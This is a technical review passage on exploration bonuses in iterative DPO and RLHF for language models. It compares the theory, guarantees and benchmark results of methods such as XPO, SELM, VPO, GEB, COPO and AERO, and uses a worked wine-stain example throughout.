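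The first part is positive if π gives the reference model's responses a higher average log-probability than the optimal policy does. It measures missing optimism, and the bonus pushes it down. In the wine example at β = 1, the reference model falls short of the optimum by 0.101. It correctly predicts no lead over itself, so the entire shortfall is missing optimism, and its own predictions would not reveal it.

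Now suppose a policy is optimal for the true rewards, except that it overestimates the bleach answer's reward as 9 instead of −3. It gives that answer 78% of the time and falls short of the optimum by 7.9. Its optimism contributes −1.5 to this total, and its wrong predictions contribute 9.4. Those predictions compare a response from the policy with one from the reference model, which is the kind of pair XPO labels next. A typical pair contains the bleach answer and the cold soak. The policy predicts that the bleach answer will win more than 99.9% of the time, but the labeler prefers the soak 98% of the time, so a single label is likely to produce a very large loss.

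If the bonus has made a policy optimistic enough, the first part is zero or negative, and any shortfall must appear as a prediction error that the labels can correct. The rest of the proof limits how often these errors can happen. Each error must involve responses that earlier rounds seldom produced, because otherwise the earlier labels would already have corrected it. Coverability bounds how many times a policy can find such responses.

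Xie and colleagues prove all of this for text that a model generates one token at a time. The proof requires that each choice of token fully determines what the model sees next, which is true when it writes a single response. They believe the DPO objective would have to change if what the model sees next also depended on chance, as it would for an agent whose tools return unpredictable results.

### Large rewards and a difficult minimization

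The remaining factor, exp(2·Rmax), arises because Bradley-Terry labels become nearly uninformative when one response is much better than the other. Raising the difference in reward from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the better response's chance of winning, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point. A label on a pair with a difference of 5 carries about 1/38 as much information about the exact difference as a label on a pair with equal rewards.

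Xie and colleagues call the exponential an intrinsic feature of the model and note that all earlier guarantees contain it. In their bound, the required number of rounds grows with the square of exp(2·Rmax), which multiplies the rounds by about 55 when Rmax is 1 and by almost 500 million when it is 5. The bound may be pessimistic, since the loss of information alone would suggest a much smaller factor.

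This limits XPO's advantage over passive sampling. The guarantee is useful when β is small, but much less so when rewards are large. For example, rewards of 10 and 5 at β = 0.1 are as hard for passive sampling as rewards of 1 and ½ at β = 0.01, but exp(2·Rmax) in XPO's bound is about 485 million in the first case and about 7 in the second.

Even with small rewards, XPO's bound guarantees little until many rounds have passed. In Xie and colleagues' two-response example at β = 0.01, passive sampling can stay stuck for about 134,000 rounds. If the unspecified constant in XPO's bound is 1 and δ is 5%, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 1/8 only after about 100 million rounds. Passive sampling can stay stuck that long only if β is about 0.0065 or lower. XPO would probably do far better than its bound in such a simple example, but the theorem does not prove that it beats passive sampling at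 commonly used values of β.

The theorem also assumes that the objective is minimized exactly in every round, which the bonus makes harder. In a model with a separate adjustable score for each response, the DPO loss is convex, so small downhill steps lead towards its lowest value. The bonus adds a log-probability term, which is concave, so the sum can have several local minima where those steps can get stuck. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as β shrinks, and passive exploration is also weakest when β is small. When β is large compared with the rewards, the objective becomes convex again.

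### A third response that no labeler has seen

An example with three responses shows how the bonus affects a response missing from the data. The reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and labelers have compared only the first two. Let q be the policy's probability of the third.

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. If the labels favor a ratio of 4 to 1, a policy with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 fits them as well as one with 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9, so the labels do not determine q.

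Training on them can still change q as a side effect. Suppose a model has a separate score for each response, and an update raises the first response's score by 0.5 and lowers the second's by 0.5. The first response is so common that the total of the exponentiated scores grows, and q falls from 0.1% to 0.065%. If the second response wins and the changes are reversed, q rises to 0.14%.

The bonus acts on q in a simple way. Let f be the third response's share of the calibration responses, and hold the ratio between the first two fixed. The bonus then pushes the log-odds of the third response, log( q / (1 − q) ), upwards with a strength of αβ · (q − f). A negative value means a downward push. The table gives q − f for three sets of calibration responses:

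| Calibration responses | f | q = 0.05% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full reference distribution | 0.1% | −0.0005 | 0 | +0.001 |
| 100 samples, none of them the third response | 0 | +0.0005 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| 100 samples, one of them the third response | 1% | −0.0095 | −0.009 | −0.008 |

The first row is the exact bonus with the reference model as π_cal. At q = 0.1%, where training starts, the bonus doesn't push q in either direction. It pushes q up when q is above that value and down when q is below it, so it amplifies whatever accidental change the first labels caused. SELM returns to this neutral point at the start of every round because it resets the reference model to the current policy. XPO keeps the reference model fixed, so if the policy has moved in one round, the bonus is already pushing q at the start of the next.

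A downward push is consistent with optimism because value is measured relative to the reference model. If the third response were terrible, the reference model would lose a little by giving it 0.1% of the time, so even assuming the worst about that response leaves room for a policy to improve slightly by avoiding it. Suppose the first two responses have a reward of 0, the third could have any reward from −1 to 1, and β is 0.1. The best policy would beat the reference model's average reward by 0.313 after the KL penalty if the third response's reward were 1, and by 0.0009 if it were −1.

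Exact minimization would choose the first assumption, and the resulting policy would give the third response 96% of the time. Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it can settle on the second assumption instead. The theorem assumes that training doesn't get stuck in local minima like this one.

Actual training estimates the bonus from samples, and 100 samples from the reference model omit the third response about 90% of the time. When they do, the bonus pushes q upwards at every value of q. With no label on the third response and no limit like Vmax, the objective would keep falling until the policy gave almost nothing else. When the third response appears in the samples, the push is downwards and about nine times as strong. The pushes at q = 0.1% cancel when averaged over many fresh sets of samples, which matches the exact bonus. But a method that keeps reusing the same samples, as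 XPO does, keeps pushing in whichever direction those samples set.

None of these numbers depends on whether the third response is excellent or harmful. A sampled bonus moves probability away from the responses in its sample and towards whatever else the model can produce, and only later labels can show which of those responses are good. In VPO's formula, the upward push is at most αβ. If the policy later produces the third response and it loses a comparison with the first, the DPO loss pushes it down with a strength of at least β/2 while its implicit reward is at least as high as the first response's. When α is below ½, one such loss is enough to make the net push downward. If the third response wins instead, the label and the bonus both push it up.

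## Whether the bonus favors unexplored responses, and other measures of the unexplored

In the three-response example, the exact bonus did not push the policy toward the unseen response at the start of training. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (ICLR 2026), Wendi Li, Changdae Oh and Sharon Li argue more broadly that the theory behind such bonuses gives no reason to favor unexplored responses, and that under some penalties the bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference model. Most of the dispute depends on the constant that preference labels leave undetermined.

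### A test for optimism

Li, Oh and Li count a bonus B as optimistic if it meets this condition:

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [ ∂B / ∂π(y|x) ] < 0.

The inner derivative is how much the bonus grows when the policy gives response y slightly more often. The data so far came from the distribution π_s, which combines all the policies up to the current round. Under the condition, the bonus gives a stronger upward push to responses those policies rarely gave than to ones they gave often. Nobody can compute π_s for a real training run, so Li, Oh and Li use the reference model instead.

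They apply the test to J(r), the best achievable value in VPO's objective. Their first lemma states that subtracting a multiple of J(r) from the misfit leaves the resulting policies unchanged. The proof replaces r with DPO's implicit reward, which gives

J = β log E_ref[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = β log 1 = 0.

The average is 1 because the reference probabilities cancel and the policy's probabilities add up to 1. A bonus that equals zero for every policy cannot favor any response.

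The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence, one of a family of α-divergences that also includes the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and the Hellinger distance. If the penalty is the forward KL divergence instead, the bonus becomes −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is highest when the policy equals the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 90% and 10% of the time, and the policy has moved to 70% and 30%. The bonus is then −0.116β, whereas it would be zero if the policy still matched the reference model. Li, Oh and Li prove that the bonus also pulls the policy towards the reference model for a wide class of divergences.

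### The missing constant

Preference labels determine rewards only up to a constant, so the value of J(r), and therefore the bonus, depends on how that constant is chosen.

In the earlier three-response example, with β = 0.1 and reference probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, the first two responses have equal rewards and no labeler has seen the third. The labels fit equally well whether the third response's reward is the same as the others' or higher by 1.

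| How the constant is fixed | J if the third response is equal | J if it is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z(x) = 1, as in DPO's implicit reward | 0 | 0 |
| The first response has reward 0 | 0 | 0.314 |
| The reference model's average reward is 0 | 0 | 0.313 |

In the first row, setting Z(x) to 1 lowers every reward in the favorable case by 0.314, exactly the advantage that J should measure. The lemma's algebra is correct for that row.

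Cen, Mei and colleagues had already avoided the problem in 2024 by centering rewards on a calibration distribution before substituting the policy. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the centering in its definition of a reward function's value, which is the best KL-regularized improvement over the calibration policy. Any constant added to the reward therefore cancels.

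Centering on the reference model also reverses the result for other divergences. A policy identical to the reference model then has an average reward of zero and incurs no penalty, whatever the divergence. The best achievable value can't be below zero, and it equals zero only if the reference model is already optimal. The bonus is therefore lowest at the reference model and pushes the policy away from it. With the forward KL penalty, the centered bonus is

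β · [ χ²(π_ref ‖ π) − KL(π_ref ‖ π) ],

where χ² is the sum of π_ref²/π over all responses, minus one. The move from 90/10 to 70/30 now earns +0.074β.

Li, Oh and Li grant that the earlier methods work as implemented. The average log-probability term in SELM, XPO and VPO meets their condition, and they list all three as special cases of their own formula. Their remaining objections concern the derivations. For example, VPO's derivation calls for a calibration distribution with an average reward of zero, but in practice VPO uses rejected responses. The zero average is easy to satisfy for any fixed distribution, since adding a suitable constant to the reward is enough. The problem is that the set of rejected responses changes with the policy and the labels, while the theorem about VPO's regret assumes a fixed distribution. The lemma does not affect XPO's guarantee, because the proof of that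 guarantee uses the log-probability term directly.

The criticism is therefore still a valid warning to anyone who derives a new bonus from J(r) without fixing the constant, especially under a different divergence, but it does not show that the published bonuses have no effect.

The test for optimism is also weaker than it looks, because a bonus can pass it without initially making rare responses more likely. The test compares responses that have the same probability under the current policy but different probabilities under the reference model. No such responses exist at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. The derivative of the log-probability bonus is proportional to −π_ref/π, which is −1 for every response at that point, so the bonus doesn't favor any response over another.

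### The repaired bonus

The general exploratory bonus (GEB) that Li, Oh and Li propose has the form

B = β · E_ref[ u · f′(u) − f(u) ],

where f is the function that defines the divergence and u depends on the policy's probability of the response. In the simplest versions, u falls as that probability rises. For the usual KL penalty, f(u) = u log u − u + 1, and the expression in brackets reduces to u − 1. Choosing u = 2 − π(y|x) gives

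B = β − β · E_ref[ π(y|x) ].

The bonus lowers the average probability that the policy gives to the reference model's responses. Its derivative with respect to π(y|x) is −β·π_ref(y|x), so it pushes down strongly on responses that are common under the reference model and hardly at all on rare ones.

This bonus acts from the first step, unlike the exact log-probability bonus. If the model in the wine example has a separate adjustable score for each answer and β = 1, the gradient with respect to those scores is −0.088 for the soak, +0.082 for the salt, +0.006 for the peroxide and +0.0006 for the bleach. All three less common answers become more probable, but most of the increase goes to the salt, which was already the second most common.

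The bonus also has a problem of scale that the example doesn't show. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and the gradient of this bonus would be just as small. In one mathematics experiment, Li, Oh and Li gave the bonus a weight of 50, which is far too small to compensate, so a working implementation presumably rescales the probabilities, for instance by averaging over tokens. They also compute the bonus only on rejected responses, to keep the preferred ones from losing probability. The bonus then adds to the downward push that the DPO loss already applies to rejected responses.

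GEB treats a response as unexplored if its reference probability is low, but this is a rough proxy for uncertainty about its reward. By the tenth round, labelers may have compared the peroxide answer thousands of times, yet its probability under a fixed reference model is still 1%. A cold-soak answer in Elizabethan English is extremely improbable, but labels on ordinary soak answers remove most of the uncertainty about its reward. And labelers may never have compared two particular answers with each other, even if the reference model gives both constantly.

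### Optimism about win rates

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, keep the optimism but apply it to win rates instead of rewards. Their bonus is

G(π) = E[ σ( β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) ) ],

where y comes from the policy and y′ from a second model, the sampler. This is the policy's predicted chance of beating the sampler, according to its own implicit rewards. Computing it takes a response from each model and the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model. Because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, the bonus levels off. Raising the predicted lead from 5 to 10 adds less than one percentage point.

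The aim is to remove the factor exp(2·Rmax), which enters guarantees like XPO's because labels provide little information when one response is far better than the other. XPO draws the second response in each pair from the reference model, so its comparisons become one-sided as the policy improves. Suppose the reference model's typical response has a reward of 0, the policy's has 5, and the best possible response has 6. The policy's response beats the reference model's 99.3% of the time and the best response beats it 99.8% of the time, so detecting the difference takes many labels. Against a response with a reward of 5, they would win 50% and 73% of the time.

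The bonus alone does not solve this problem. With a fixed sampler, Chen and colleagues obtain a guarantee only on a par with earlier ones. The improvement comes from replacing the sampler at intervals:

1. Freeze a sampler, and use it to supply the second response in every pair.
2. Train the policy with the bonus for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Make the resulting policy the sampler for the next interval.

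The key lemma shows that when a response is at most one unit of reward better than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·Rmax times its shortfall in win rate against the sampler. So either the policy has gained more than one unit of reward on the sampler, or a small gap in win rate implies a small gap in reward. On the order of Rmax intervals are then enough, and the number of labels grows polynomially with Rmax instead of exponentially. This settles a question that Xie and colleagues had left open, but the guarantee applies only to reward, without the KL penalty.

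In the implemented version, as Li, Oh and Li describe it, the bonus lowers the implicit rewards of the reference model's responses, much as XPO's does. Unlike with XPO, the effect fades once a response's implicit reward is far below zero.

### Counting with coin flips

All the bonuses so far depend on probabilities that language models assign. A more direct approach is to count how often each response has appeared. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, call their version COPO:

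maximize over π: −(DPO loss) + α · E[ 1 / √( N(x, y) + λ ) ].

The average is over the policy's own responses, N(x, y) is the number of times response y to prompt x has appeared, and λ is a positive constant. With λ = 1, a new response gets a bonus of 1, and a response that has appeared 99 times before gets 0.1. The bonus is derived from an upper confidence bound for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. For such rewards, Bai and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, though their bound grows exponentially with the size of the weights.

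Since almost every long response is new, COPO estimates counts with a coin-flipping network, a method from earlier reinforcement learning research. Each time a response appears in the data, the algorithm flips a set of fair coins and records each as +1 or −1. A small network learns to predict these flips from the language model's last hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes just before it predicts a token. Because the flips are random, the network minimizes its squared error by predicting the average of all the flips recorded for that response.

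The size of this average reveals the count. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the flips of one coin over n appearances, and let z be their average. Then

z² = (1/n²) · ( c₁² + … + cₙ² + products of different flips ).

Each square equals 1, so the squares add up to n. Each product of two different flips is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages to zero. The expected value of z² is therefore n/n² = 1/n. For two appearances, the possible averages are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and their squares average ½.

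A single coin gives a very noisy estimate of 1/n. If a response has appeared twice and its two flips cancel, the estimate is zero, as if the response had appeared infinitely many times. Averaging z² over many coins reduces the noise. With 20 coins, the typical error is about a third of 1/n when n is large. The square root of the average approximates the bonus, 1/√n, without storing a count.

The network also generalizes. Two wordings of the soak answer have similar hidden states but different coin flips, so the network tends to average across them and treat the second wording as a near repeat. This makes the count usable for text. But when a hidden state is unlike any in the data, no recorded flips determine the network's output. If that output happens to be near zero, the formula treats a completely new response as very familiar.

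COPO needs a pass through a frozen language model for each response and a network with hidden layers of only 32 and 20 units, which it retrains each round. But it counts appearances in the previous policy's output, and ten appearances may not yield ten informative labels. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the bonus can reward length, because a response may count as novel just for being longer.

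### Distance in hidden-state space

An elliptical bonus measures how far a response, or the difference between two responses, lies from what earlier data have covered. Zhang and colleagues use it in a method they call DEPO. They average a frozen model's last-layer hidden states over a response's tokens and compress the result to 512 numbers, φ(x, y). For a pair of responses, the feature vector is ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The uncertainty radius is

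b = γ · √( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ ), where V = λI + Σ ψₛψₛᵀ.

The sum runs over past comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the scale. A direction that many comparisons have covered has a large entry in V and so a small radius.

Suppose two numbers describe each answer to the wine question. The soak answer is at (0, 0), salt at (1, 0), peroxide at (0, 1) and bleach at (0.6, 0.8). Labelers have compared the soak with the salt 99 times and nothing else. With λ = 1, V has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table gives the radius for a comparison of each answer with the soak, with γ = 1:

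| Answer | ψ | After 99 soak–salt labels | After one more label, soak–bleach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Peroxide | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Bleach and ammonia | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The radius for the salt is small because the 99 labels all lie in that direction. The label on the bleach answer reduces the radius for the peroxide answer by about a fifth, although no labeler has seen the peroxide answer. This reduction is correct if the reward is a weighted sum of these two numbers. If the features fail to separate a safe chemical from a toxic mixture, the radius shrinks without good reason.

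In theory, DEPO adds this radius to the predicted lead inside Chen and colleagues' bonus:

G(π) = E[ σ( predicted lead of y over y′ + b ) ].

This is an upper confidence bound on the win rate. Estimating it exactly would take fresh samples from the policy at every update, so the implemented objective uses stored pairs. For each pair, it adds σ(implicit reward of y′ + b), where y′ is the response from the sampler. This term pushes up the probability of y′ with a strength proportional to the slope of σ, which is largest at zero. At the start of training, when the implicit reward is zero, a larger radius b weakens the push because the slope falls from 0.25 at b = 0 to 0.20 at b = 1. A larger radius strengthens the push only if training has already lowered the implicit reward below −b/2.

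That partly suits Zhang and colleagues' stated purpose of keeping the policy from abandoning a response on little evidence. But their default setting scales the radius so that a typical pair has b of about 0.02, which changes the slope by at most 2%. For most pairs, the implemented term would be nearly the same without the radius, and it raises the probability of y′ even if the labeler rejected y′.

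*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to single responses. It measures a response's novelty as hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where h is the response's averaged hidden state and Σ is built like V from the hidden states of other responses. The experiments are mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so they need no preference labels.

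The first leaves the language model unchanged. The algorithm samples a large pool of responses, picks one at random, and then repeatedly adds the response that is most novel relative to those already picked. Only the picked responses go to the checker. Tuyls and colleagues note that this saves checks but not computation, since the model still generates the whole pool. It makes sense when judgments are expensive, as with expert labelers.

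The second adds a multiple of the novelty score to the reward during training. Σ covers only the responses just sampled for the same prompt. If three responses in a group are at (1, 0) and a fourth is at (0, 1), with λ = 1, the first three score ¼ each and the fourth scores ½. Because Σ excludes earlier rounds, a response that has appeared once in every group since training began still scores as novel.

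### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that train on the same labels from different random starting weights. Their scores become similar where labels are plentiful but can stay far apart where labels are scarce. In AERO, Singhal and colleagues preserve these differences by penalizing each member for moving away from its own initial weights. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, attach 100 pairs of small networks to the hidden state of a 9-billion-parameter reward model. One network in each pair has fixed random weights, and the other learns to correct its output where there are labels. The added networks increase the parameter count by less than 5%.

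One way to use an ensemble is Thompson sampling: draw one plausible reward function at random and choose the response it scores highest. The method in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), called SEA, picks the first response in a pair this way. For the second, it has two options. If the system is serving users while it learns, SEA draws further reward functions until one favors a different response. If labelers are judging responses only to improve a later model, it chooses

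y′ = the response that maximizes Var[ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) ],

where the variance is across plausible reward functions. In this theoretical form, the search covers every possible response, which is infeasible for text.

AERO chooses from 20 responses sampled from the policy. When it selects a pair for the main labeler, it uses a randomly chosen ensemble member to determine the first response, then picks the second response whose reward difference from the first varies most across members. Asghari and colleagues sample 16 responses, consider all 120 pairs, and select the pair whose predicted win rate varies most. In one of their examples, where the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the predicted win rate varies least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

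Whether the variance is in rewards or win rates can change the choice completely. Suppose three ensemble members score the wine answers as follows:

| Member | Cold soak | Salt | Peroxide | Bleach and ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −9 |

Thompson sampling picks the peroxide answer a third of the time and the soak otherwise. It never picks the bleach answer, because no member ranks it first. If the soak is the first response, the variance in win rates is 0.039 for the peroxide answer and 0.00007 for the bleach answer, so SEA's variance rule chooses the peroxide answer. The members differ over how bad the bleach answer is, so its variance in reward differences is 6, compared with 0.7 for the peroxide answer. AERO's rule therefore chooses the bleach answer, although all three members predict that it will lose.

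AERO also filters out pairs with predicted win rates near 50%, on the grounds that their labels are mostly noise. It computes the entropy of each member's predicted win rate, which is highest at 50%, and drops the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. In this example, the peroxide answer averages 0.61 and is dropped, while the bleach answer is well below the threshold. The filter works better when members are confident in opposite directions. If one predicts 95% and another 5%, the average entropy is only 0.2 and the pair is kept. But members may also predict win rates near 50% for a pair they have learned nothing about, and the filter would treat that pair as close to even.

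None of these selection rules can choose a response that the policy has not sampled. If two of 20 sampled candidates are chosen at random, each has a 10% chance of reaching the labeler, so even a perfect rule can raise that chance at most tenfold. Selection can also affect later sampling, but only through the labels that the chosen pairs receive.

Optimism, novelty and disagreement can favor different responses. A page of random letters is novel, but the members of an ensemble trained on similar gibberish would all score it low, so an optimistic method would not favor it. The bleach answer in the table above produces disagreement, but optimism does not favor it either. Disagreement can also be low when the next label is unpredictable. If labelers have split evenly over two answers a thousand times, the ensemble's members can all predict that each answer wins about half the time.

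| Method | What it favors | Main criterion | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, VPO, XPO | Giving calibration responses less often | Optimism | Training objective |
| GEB, Li, Oh and Li | Giving the reference model's common responses less often | Novelty relative to the reference model | Training objective |
| Chen and colleagues | A high predicted win rate against the sampler | Optimism | Training objective |
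| COPO, Bai and colleagues | Responses with a low estimated count | Novelty | Training objective |
| DEPO, Zhang and colleagues | A high possible win rate, with a margin for directions that past pairs have not covered | Optimism, with a margin based on novelty | Training objective, on stored pairs |
| Tuyls and colleagues, in training | Hidden states unlike the rest of the group | Novelty | Training objective, through the reward |
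| Tuyls and colleagues, in selection | Hidden states unlike those already picked | Novelty | Choice among sampled responses |
| SEA, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* | The best response under a random plausible reward function, then an uncertain opponent | Disagreement, with some optimism in the first choice | Choice of responses |
| AERO, Singhal and colleagues | The favorite of a random ensemble member, then the opponent with the most variable reward difference | Disagreement, with some optimism in the first choice | Choice among 20 sampled responses |
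| Asghari and colleagues | The pair with the most variable predicted win rate | Disagreement | Choice among 16 sampled responses |

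## What the experiments measured and found

Developers have tested most of these bonuses in much the same way. They start with an open model of 7 or 8 billion parameters that already follows instructions, then train it for three rounds of iterative DPO with the bonus added to the loss. The prompts usually come from UltraFeedback, a data set of about 61,000 single-turn requests, each with a pair of existing responses. A reward or preference model labels the new pairs of responses. SELM, COPO and the main benchmark test of VPO used PairRM for this, which has only 0.4 billion parameters.

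The main outcome is a win rate. In AlpacaEval 2, a version of GPT-4 judges whether the trained model's response to each prompt is better than a reference response. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard uses a similar comparison on harder prompts, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of ten.

### Gains over the same training without a bonus

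Three rounds of online training improve a model greatly even without a bonus, so the bonus's effect is best measured against the same training without it. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed SELM, report that their two models gained 16.24 and 11.75 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 over the starting models. Iterative DPO with no bonus gained 14.18 and 10.25 points, so the bonus added about 2.1 and 1.5 points.

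This table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last three columns give the lead over iterative DPO after each round, in percentage points:

| Method and starting model | No bonus, round 3 | Bonus, round 3 | Lead, round 1 | Lead, round 2 | Lead, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 27.33% | 29.35% | −1.13 | +0.97 | +2.02 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 22.19% | 24.25% | −0.01 | −0.28 | +2.06 |
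| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.17% | 34.67% | +0.20 | −0.38 | +1.50 |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | 22.19% | 22.15% | +2.00 | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| COPO, Zephyr-7B | 22.19% | 26.91% | +5.90 | +5.09 | +4.72 |
| COPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.17% | 35.54% | +2.79 | +0.39 | +2.37 |

XPO also scored higher on Arena-Hard (27.2% to 24.9%) and on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics (76.0% to 72.9%). Xie and colleagues compared it with an openly released model whose developers had trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO generated. That model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7%) and lower on Arena-Hard (23.1%). Generating more responses therefore achieved about as much as the bonus.

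Mei and colleagues emphasize VPO's first-round result, 22.53%, which is higher than iterative DPO reached in any round. The table shows no lead for VPO because the two methods were level by the third round. For COPO on Zephyr, Bai and colleagues compare the second-round result, 27.21%, with iterative DPO's third-round result. Comparing both methods at the third round reduces COPO's lead from 5.0 points to 4.7.

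The rows are also not fully independent, because three methods are compared with the same DPO results on Zephyr. Mei and colleagues took their DPO results from the SELM experiments, and the DPO figures that Bai and colleagues report match SELM's to the last digit. If that DPO training happened to go badly, all three leads are too high. For VPO and COPO, the lead also includes the effect of any other differences between their set-ups and SELM's. Some of VPO's own results are doubtful too, because its second-round win rates, with and without length control, match SELM's exactly, which could be a copying error.

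### When the lead appears

In the first round of all four methods, the labeler judges responses from the starting model or the existing data set. The bonus can change the first-round policy through the loss, but it cannot yet have affected which responses the labeler judges. If a bonus helps by exploring, its lead should be small or negative after the first round and grow later.

XPO and SELM show this pattern. XPO began 1.1 points behind and finished 2.0 points ahead, even though Xie and colleagues set the bonus weight to zero in the third round. The bonus could still affect that round because the new responses came from the second-round policy, which was trained with the bonus.

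COPO's lead over iterative DPO, by contrast, was largest after the first round on both Zephyr and Llama, before the labeler had received any responses from a policy trained with the bonus. On Zephyr, something other than better data must explain that 5.9-point lead. The bonus may improve the policy directly by acting as a regularizer that limits how closely the policy fits the labels, or the two groups' training set-ups may have differed. Over the next two rounds on Zephyr, COPO gained only 0.5 points, while iterative DPO gained 1.7.

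### How much could be chance

Xie and colleagues warn that training runs with different random seeds, which set things like the order of the data, can differ by 3 to 4 points on the chat benchmarks. They ran each method once, so a 2-point lead could easily be chance. The round-by-round patterns could also be chance.

The experiments in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* address this problem most directly. Li, Oh and Li trained two models, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-SFT, for three rounds with a reward model as labeler. They then drew 64 responses to each held-out UltraFeedback prompt and computed a win rate against the starting model. They also ran the three earlier methods in the same set-up:

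| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB, linear version | 81.00% | 74.34% |
| GEB, reciprocal version | 80.00% | 74.76% |
| GEB, arctanh version | 79.71% | 74.98% |

SELM, XPO and VPO each beat the baseline on one model and lost to it on the other. One would expect this if their true effects in this set-up were close to zero. All three versions of GEB, which differ in how the bonus depends on a response's probability, beat the baseline on both models.

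The best GEB version led by 2.6 points on Mistral and 1.9 on Llama, but part of that lead could come from selection, because Li, Oh and Li tried several bonus weights for each version and reported the best result. Repeated runs of the same method varied with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so even if the choice of weight made no difference, the best of five runs would average about 1.2 points above the mean.

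Li, Oh and Li also repeated the main comparison five times. Without a bonus, the average win rate was 77.5% on Mistral and 72.9% on Llama. The GEB versions averaged 79.6% to 80.6% on Mistral and 73.9% to 74.6% on Llama. Five of these six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, all except the linear version on Llama (p = 0.145). Across all three divergences they tested, 13 of 18 comparisons were significant without a correction for the number of tests, compared with about one expected by chance.

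These repeated runs are the best evidence that a bonus can raise win rates on ordinary prompts, by 1 to 3 points. They also indicate that a single run of each method is weak evidence. The standard deviation is about 1 point for one run and about 1.5 for the difference between two, so two equally good methods would differ by at least 2 points almost a fifth of the time. Xie and colleagues' warning suggests that AlpacaEval is even noisier.

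The gains were less consistent on other tests. On AlpacaEval 2, the linear version of GEB raised the Llama model's win rate from 25.7% to 28.3%, but the arctanh version, which had the highest win rate on UltraFeedback prompts, lowered it to 24.9%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all three versions beat the baseline of 67.6% by 0.8 to 3.4 points. The training prompts were general requests, so the MATH-500 result is some evidence that the bonus did not damage other abilities.

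Li, Oh and Li also tested the uncentered bonus they had criticized on theoretical grounds. With the usual KL penalty, that bonus is always zero, so the results matched the baseline. With two other penalties, it lowered the win rate by 1.2 to 3.6 points in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.6 points in the fourth. This supports their warning about using the bonus with other penalties.

### Prompts whose good answers are improbable

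Ordinary chat prompts are a poor test of exploration. A model that already follows instructions answers most of them reasonably well, so at least one of the two samples shown to the labeler is usually worth reinforcing. The theory predicts a large benefit from exploration only when good responses are improbable under the reference model.

Li, Oh and Li constructed such a case from about 17,000 mathematics problems:

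1. Sample two answers to each problem from the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B.
2. Discard the problem if either answer is correct. This removed about 5,000 problems and left 12,000.
3. Train on the rest, with pairs that each contain one correct and one wrong answer. A program checks correctness, so no reward model is involved.
4. Compare DPO with and without the bonus on three other sets of problems.

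They measured pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct:

| Test | DPO | DPO with GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

The gains of 7 to 8 points on OlympiadBench and 5 to 6 on AIME are the best evidence that a bonus helps when good responses are improbable. They are much larger than the gains on chat prompts, and all three versions produced them. Because the labels come from a checker, the policy could not have gained by exploiting a reward model's preference for length or style. The OlympiadBench result is more reliable because AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there is fewer than two problems.

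The filter is weak, however. A problem that the reference model solves 30% of the time has a 49% chance of passing it, and one solved 1% of the time has a 98% chance. The training set therefore mixes moderately and extremely difficult problems. A problem supplies a pair only if at least one sampled answer is correct, so the most difficult ones contribute nothing until the policy happens to solve them. The experiment shows what a bonus can do for uncommon answers, but not for answers with a probability of one in a million.

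The results also suggest that the benefit shrinks as correct answers become rarer. GEB solved about 30% of the MATH-500 problems that plain DPO failed, 16% to 19% of those on OlympiadBench, and 7% to 8% of those on AIME, the hardest of the three tests for this model. These percentages assume that the net gain equals the number of newly solved problems.

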